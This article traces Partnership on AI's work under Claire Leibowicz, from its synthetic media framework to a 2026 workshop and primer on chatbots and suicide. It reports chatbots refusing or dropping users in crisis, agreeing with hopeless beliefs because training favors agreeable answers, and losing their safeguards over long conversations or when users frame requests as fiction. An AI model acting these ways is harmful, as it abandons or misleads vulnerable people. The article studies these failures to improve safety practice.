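Leibowicz had led both of the projects she was examining, worked full time for PAI and knew many of the interviewees. She discloses all this in the paper and says she did the research in her own time, without editorial control by PAI. She included policymakers partly because they might be more critical. Interviewees may still have been polite to the person who had run the process, so their criticism deserves more weight than their praise. An industry participant who had worked on voluntary commitments called them "not effective at motivating action of any kind". A civil society participant said that PAI had a financial interest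 in keeping Facebook happy, but that it had just enough distance to be useful.

The interviews are good evidence of how insiders think, but they cannot establish whether the framework changed what companies built, which Leibowicz did not try to measure.

### Does a voluntary code bind anyone?

Doubts about PAI's influence over companies predate the framework. The digital rights group Access Now resigned on October 13, 2020, after about a year as a member. It said in its letter that it had not found that PAI "influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". It also wanted outright bans on technologies such as facial recognition for mass surveillance, and saw that PAI would not support them.

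Terah Lyons, then PAI's executive director, replied in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* (2020) that changing an industry takes time. Lyons cited Facebook's and Microsoft's participation in the Deepfake Detection Challenge as a sign of progress. That was a weak example, since Facebook had set up and paid for the contest.

Hany Farid, a deepfake researcher at Berkeley, raised the same objection on the day the framework launched. "Voluntary guidelines and principles rarely work," he told MIT Technology Review (2023). Companies that had not signed, such as Stability AI, which develops image generators, could carry on as before. Farid wanted watermarks to be mandatory and app stores and cloud providers to ban services for making nonconsensual sexual deepfakes. Daniel Leufer of Access Now criticized the framework for ignoring toxic material in training data.

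Leibowicz and Cardona concede much of this. Responding to the charge that companies use voluntary codes to hold off regulation, they write, "This is often true." But they argue that governments had no rules that could keep pace with the technology, that practices tested by real organizations could inform later laws, and that PAI could at least enforce the duty to report. WITNESS, unlike Access Now, thought it worth staying. Its *Building human rights oriented guidelines for synthetic media* (2023) explains that WITNESS took part so that the framework would reflect threats to vulnerable communities around the world.

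The defense holds for the narrow claim that PAI demanded a report from every signer and got one, which is more than critics of voluntary codes might have predicted. It is harder to show that the signers changed their behavior. The Partnership on AI's *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (2025) credits the cases with helping a dating app authenticate profiles and a newsroom fit AI risks into its standards, but these are PAI's own summaries of what signers wrote about themselves.

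Farid's point about outsiders also stands. Thorn and Stanford researchers wrote case studies on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and PAI concluded from them that labels are not enough. Preventing such images requires action by those who develop, release and host the models, including companies that never signed the guidelines.

### Influence on policy and the 2025 recommendations

Policymakers and advocates have cited the framework "from NIST to the EU AI Act", according to *AI & Human Connection* by the Partnership on AI (PAI). That page doesn't identify a passage in any NIST document or in the Act. PAI's other documents support the smaller claim that it advised both NIST, the US standards agency, and the EU. It sent comments on NIST's draft report about synthetic content (Partnership on AI, 2024) and later joined a working group on the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide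 to applying the Act's transparency rules. Neither shows that officials adopted or cited the framework.

The advice to the EU drew on a 2024 glossary of indirect disclosure methods that Leibowicz wrote with Cardona. The Partnership on AI's *Advancing Transparency of AI-Generated Media in the EU Code of Practice* recommends using three methods together: watermarks, signed metadata and fingerprints, which identify a file by matching it against a stored record. The code is voluntary, like the framework, and an early draft also followed the framework in calling for marking to be built into the AI models themselves. A later draft dropped this. PAI objected that major companies had supported the idea in 2023, but granted that it could burden small and open-source developers.

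*Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (Leibowicz and Cardona, 2025), published on June 17, 2025, turned the 18 cases into recommendations under seven themes. Several extend the framework's ideas. The paper recommends that organizations seek consent even before using public material that shows real people, and that they disclose the origin of authentic media as well as synthetic. It also recommends that labels be prominent on high-risk content and subtle elsewhere, and that builders and platforms review their policies every quarter and test whether users in different regions understand their labels.

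Other recommendations go further than PAI had in 2023. Leibowicz and Cardona ask builders to keep child sexual abuse material out of training data, which addresses a small part of Leufer's criticism. They suggest outside verification for high-stakes uses, although PAI had declined to audit anyone itself. They urge governments to consider strict disclosure rules for synthetic media in elections. They still call for an industry-wide threshold for when an edit counts as material, an issue that had come up in the first cases more than a year earlier.

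## From synthetic media to chatbots and mental health, 2025–2026

PAI began working on chatbots in 2025, the same year Leibowicz and Cardona drew recommendations from the 18 synthetic media cases. Its new AI and Human Connection program covers AI systems that people talk to, confide in and sometimes treat as friends.

The Partnership on AI (PAI) had focused its media work mainly on people using AI to mislead other people. In *How Can AI Fortify Informed and Connected Communities?* (2025), the post announcing the program, PAI argued that people were now also forming relationships with AI, for romance, therapy or company, while getting more of their information from chatbots. PAI treats these as a single problem because a system built to inform people can start to feel like a friend, and one built for company can shape what its users believe. Leibowicz had explored a similar subject as a student,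 when she studied how adolescents decide whom to trust online.

The program took over the Synthetic Media Framework, which PAI still promotes, and the 2019 work on collaboration between people and AI. PAI thought the framework's advice on disclosure, consent and documentation could be adapted to humanlike chatbots. Some of that advice will not help much, because someone who confides in ChatGPT already knows that it is AI and gains little from a label. Deciding how the chatbot should respond is the harder problem.

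PAI also set up a new Steering Committee, modeled on the one that had helped write the framework. The first members it announced were experts from Thorn, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Knight First Amendment Institute (which works on free speech) and CBC. It promised the full list for late 2025. Thorn and CBC had signed the framework. None of the four is an AI company or specializes in mental health, which was not yet the program's main concern. PAI was then planning a workshop to draw up a broad roadmap for research, policy and technology, but it narrowed the subject to suicide and self-harm before the workshop took place.

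### A new title and an unfinished doctorate

The 2025 International Symposium on Online Journalism listed Leibowicz as head of the AI and Media Integrity Program. By March 3, 2026, her title had changed. Tech Policy Press introduced her as PAI's Director of AI, Trust, and Society when it published *How Collaboration Can Enable Action on AI and Mental Health* (Leibowicz and Saltz, 2026) that day, though the author profile at the foot of the article still gave her old title. The latest dated source for the new title is *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer that PAI released in May 2026.

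She was still a doctoral candidate in March 2026, according to Tech Policy Press. Her Oxford Internet Institute profile also lists her as a student, with no end date, but it may be out of date because it still shows her old job.

### The case against refusing to talk

Emily Saltz, her co-author on the article and the primer, had worked with her at PAI on the studies of misinformation labels and by then ran a research and design consultancy, Saltern Studio. Their article starts from the fact that people already use general-purpose chatbots for mental health support. Chatbots are cheap, always available and seemingly private, while human care is often expensive, scarce or stigmatized. Researchers at Stanford cite an estimate by OpenAI that more than a million users show suicidal intent in conversations with its chatbots each week.

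Leibowicz and Saltz argue that chatbots could hurt people by refusing all such conversations, which a company worried about harm or lawsuits might program them to do. They say refusal would leave people alone in a crisis and could miss a chance to direct someone to lifesaving help.

Their primer has the better evidence for this. By some counts, more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment. Some avoid helplines because they fear a police visit or being hospitalized against their will. If a chatbot gives such a person a phone number and stops talking, it may end the only conversation they were willing to have. Saltz and Leibowicz also cite research on adolescents with depression and anxiety in which a "warm handoff", where a provider personally connects a patient to further care, worked significantly better than an electronic referral.

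All of this evidence is indirect, because the handoff research studied human providers and none of it establishes that a longer conversation with a chatbot prevents suicide. OpenAI has also found that its safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on, which makes longer conversations riskier. The argument against cutting people off abruptly is therefore quite strong, but it is a much weaker case for letting chatbots act as therapists, which Leibowicz and Saltz do not propose.

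Most of the article is about why companies have not worked out a better response. Clinical research takes years, but AI companies change their products constantly, so they have to act before the evidence is conclusive. Leibowicz and Saltz suggest that companies use case studies and in-depth interviews in the meantime, and accept findings that hurt their business. The companies also work on the same problems separately and consult the same small pool of clinicians and affected users. Even where privacy, liability or competition prevents them from sharing data, they could tell each other which interventions they have tried. Finally, outsiders cannot judge the companies' internal tests, so the field needs independent evaluation.

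Leibowicz and Saltz propose collaboration across sectors as the remedy, which is the service PAI provides, and the article announces PAI's workshop that week. In their third point, which depends least on PAI, they name the UK AI Security Institute and Transluce, an independent research lab, as organizations already building the basis for outside evaluation.

### The workshop at OpenAI

On March 5 and 6, 2026, PAI brought more than 50 people to OpenAI's offices in New York. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft took part, along with the American Psychological Association, Mental Health America, Crisis Text Line, Common Sense Media and people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The primer's acknowledgments do not list Google, xAI or DeepSeek, but they do not name every participant.

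PAI chose suicide prevention as a pilot because people broadly agree on the stakes and clinicians already have frameworks for it. The group also discussed self-injury without suicidal intent, a distinct behavior that often occurs in the same people. According to PAI's *When A Chatbot Becomes Your Therapist* (2026), participants debated whether chatbots should actively keep talking to users in crisis, whether they should do more than link to a crisis line, and how companies could share findings without exposing users' private conversations.

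The sessions ran under a modified Chatham House Rule. Participants could use what they heard, but could not attribute it to a person or organization without consent. This probably made company staff more candid, but it also means outsiders cannot check what any company admitted or hold it to what it said. In PAI's synthetic media cases, by contrast, each signer had to describe its decisions publicly and under its own name.

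OpenAI was an awkward host because it makes ChatGPT, the best-known product under discussion. Masters of Scale's *Can AI be the new frontier for mental health support?* reported that the company was facing seven lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to suicides or mental health breakdowns. Hosting let OpenAI associate itself with a safety effort, and some guests may have found it harder to criticize the company in its own building. PAI nevertheless described itself after the event as a "trusted, independent convener".

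Nothing indicates that OpenAI influenced the primer, which includes several findings unflattering to ChatGPT. Saltz and Leibowicz write that PAI provided the information and that it is "not intended to reflect the view of any PAI Partner organization or collaborator." This disclaimer protects the partners as much as PAI, because no company has to defend or act on anything in the document.

The choice of subjects matters more for PAI's independence than the choice of venue. PAI did not initially focus on enforcement or liability, the questions that most concern a company facing lawsuits. Saltz and Leibowicz say they wanted to lay the groundwork for formal standards and complement new laws such as California's SB 243, which covers companion chatbots. A group that needs companies to take part has good reason to begin with practices instead of blame, but this leaves others to determine who is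 responsible for harm.

### What the primer covers

Leibowicz and Saltz wrote the primer as advance reading for the workshop, after months of conversations with AI companies, clinicians, researchers and people with lived experience. They revised it lightly before release. It is meant to give engineers and clinicians a common starting point, so it opens with how clinicians assess and help people at risk.

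One lesson from that part is that no one can predict suicide well. Past attempts and self-injury are the best indicators, but most chatbots have no access to a user's history. People can also move into and out of a crisis within one conversation. Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention center, estimated that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. A chatbot that alerted the police about every user it rated as high-risk would mostly send them to people who would have survived anyway, and the visit would harm some of those people. Leibowicz's 2021 paper on deepfake detectors covered the same problem, because detectors raise many false alarms when fakes are rare.

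The primer divides a company's possible responses into three layers:

- The **model** layer is what developers train the AI to do. They can fine-tune it for safety, attack it to find weaknesses, and collect or simulate conversations with people in crisis.
- The **product** layer is what the user sees, such as the design of a referral to a crisis line. Product teams may face a conflict here, because a company that wants users to keep chatting may not want what is safest for them.
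- The **policy** layer is the rules and the review process, including when software should pass a conversation to a human reviewer.

The division is useful because each layer needs a different test. A developer can test a model with simulated conversations, but has to study real users to learn whether they notice a crisis banner or call the number on it. Testing reviewers means checking whether they apply the rules consistently.

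Saltz and Leibowicz then compare the companies' published approaches as of February 2026:

| Company and product | Published approach |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | A classifier detects possible suicide or self-harm risk and triggers a crisis banner; automated audits look for replies that agree with a user's hopeless thoughts |
| DeepSeek | No public policy on suicide or self-harm |
| Google (Gemini) | Redirects high-risk prompts to crisis resources without continuing the conversation |
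| Meta (Llama) | Gives outside developers a safety model that can block harmful replies, which they may choose not to use |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Responds with empathy, offers "grounding" exercises that direct attention to the user's surroundings, and refers users to crisis lines |
| xAI (Grok) | Prohibits promoting self-harm; shares crisis resources, reportedly inconsistently |

Most of the companies agreed that a chatbot should offer crisis resources, but they differed over whether it should also try to calm or comfort the user. As far as Saltz and Leibowicz knew, no company referred self-harm cases to the police or connected users directly to a human helper. OpenAI had said in August 2025 that it did not refer such cases to the police because of the private nature of ChatGPT conversations.

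These are mostly the companies' own descriptions, and outside tests in the primer show more mixed results. McBain and colleagues at the research organization RAND found that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were largely consistent on very low-risk and very high-risk questions but varied on those in between. Gemini did not answer a question about how many people die by suicide in the United States each year, and ChatGPT declined to recommend online resources for someone having suicidal thoughts. Yet ChatGPT and Claude directly answered some questions that could help a person do harm. Because the chatbots were too cautious on some questions and too permissive on others, a general instruction to be more careful would not fix them.

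Santos and colleagues tested six models for five behaviors chosen by mental health professionals: acknowledging the risk, showing empathy, encouraging the user to seek help, naming specific resources and inviting the user to keep talking. The models did many of these things, but few consistently gave practical support or kept the conversation open. Judd and colleagues found that one open model became less likely to invite further conversation as the signs of suicide risk increased, which is the opposite of good clinical practice. Leibowicz and Saltz warned about this kind of abandonment, though testing a model's replies cannot measure their effect on users.

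In November 2025, Common Sense Media, a children's safety organization, rated leading chatbots an "Unacceptable" risk for teenagers' mental health support. Its testers found that the chatbots handled explicit statements better than warning signs that emerged gradually in conversation.

### The gaps it names

Long conversations are the hardest technical problem in the primer. Every company except possibly DeepSeek could screen a single message for signs of suicide risk, but users can weaken the safeguards over many messages or disguise a request as fiction or research. A chatbot's memory can help it personalize support, but it can also carry a delusion from one conversation into the next. Training can also teach a chatbot to agree with users, because the people who rate its answers tend to prefer agreeable ones. A good therapist accepts a patient's pain but challenges the belief that they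 are a burden, while a chatbot that has learned to agree may accept the pain without challenging the belief.

Other gaps are institutional. Companies evaluate their own chatbots by their own standards, and workshop participants wanted shared benchmarks. They also wanted a trusted third party to hold sensitive conversation data and share it with researchers, so that it would not stay inside one company, and agreed practices for what chatbots should do before, during and after a crisis, including a workable warm handoff to human help.

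The primer has gaps, which Saltz and Leibowicz mostly acknowledge. It concentrates on English and on American companies, although about 73% of people who die by suicide live in low- and middle-income countries. It also leaves out products that other companies build on the big developers' models, and mentions companion apps such as Character.AI only in passing. Starting with the most popular chatbots makes sense if they set the standard for everyone else, but guidance that fits ChatGPT may not be enough for companion apps, where users are most likely to form close attachments.

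### Guidance still to come

A week after the workshop, PAI promised to set up a permanent advisory group, map where companies' practices agreed and differed, and publish three to five consensus best practices. It completed the mapping first, publishing *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* (Partnership on AI, 2026) on June 11, 2026, based on its own research and what company representatives had said at the workshop.

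The analysis sorts companies' responses into six types, from crisis line referrals to therapeutic techniques. It also identifies problems that better engineering alone would not solve. Some users would rather keep talking to the AI than be handed to a human. Laws in different places may contradict each other, or require measures that no evidence supports. Clinical guidance was developed for conversations between people, and nobody yet knows how much of it applies to chatbots.

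On October 8, 2026, the Partnership on AI announced a new area of work on AI and psychological well-being, along with eight new partners in mental health and well-being. The new partners have expertise in areas that the first four organizations on the Steering Committee did not specialize in. The next day, TIME published *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), which reported on new research that found chatbots good at spotting distress but often poor at referring users to help. Referral was the measure on which most companies had agreed in February, but agreeing on the policy had evidently not made their chatbots follow it reliably.

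The new workstream's main product will be guidance on how general-purpose chatbots should respond to people in a mental health crisis. The Partnership on AI is modeling it on the Synthetic Media Framework and keeping the primer's division into models, products and policies. It planned to release versions starting in late 2026, then take public comments and publish a final text in 2027. As of December 1, 2026, its program page did not include a first version. In March, Leibowicz and Saltz wrote that the companies' decisions "in the coming months" would be critical. The companies have had to make those decisions without the guidance.
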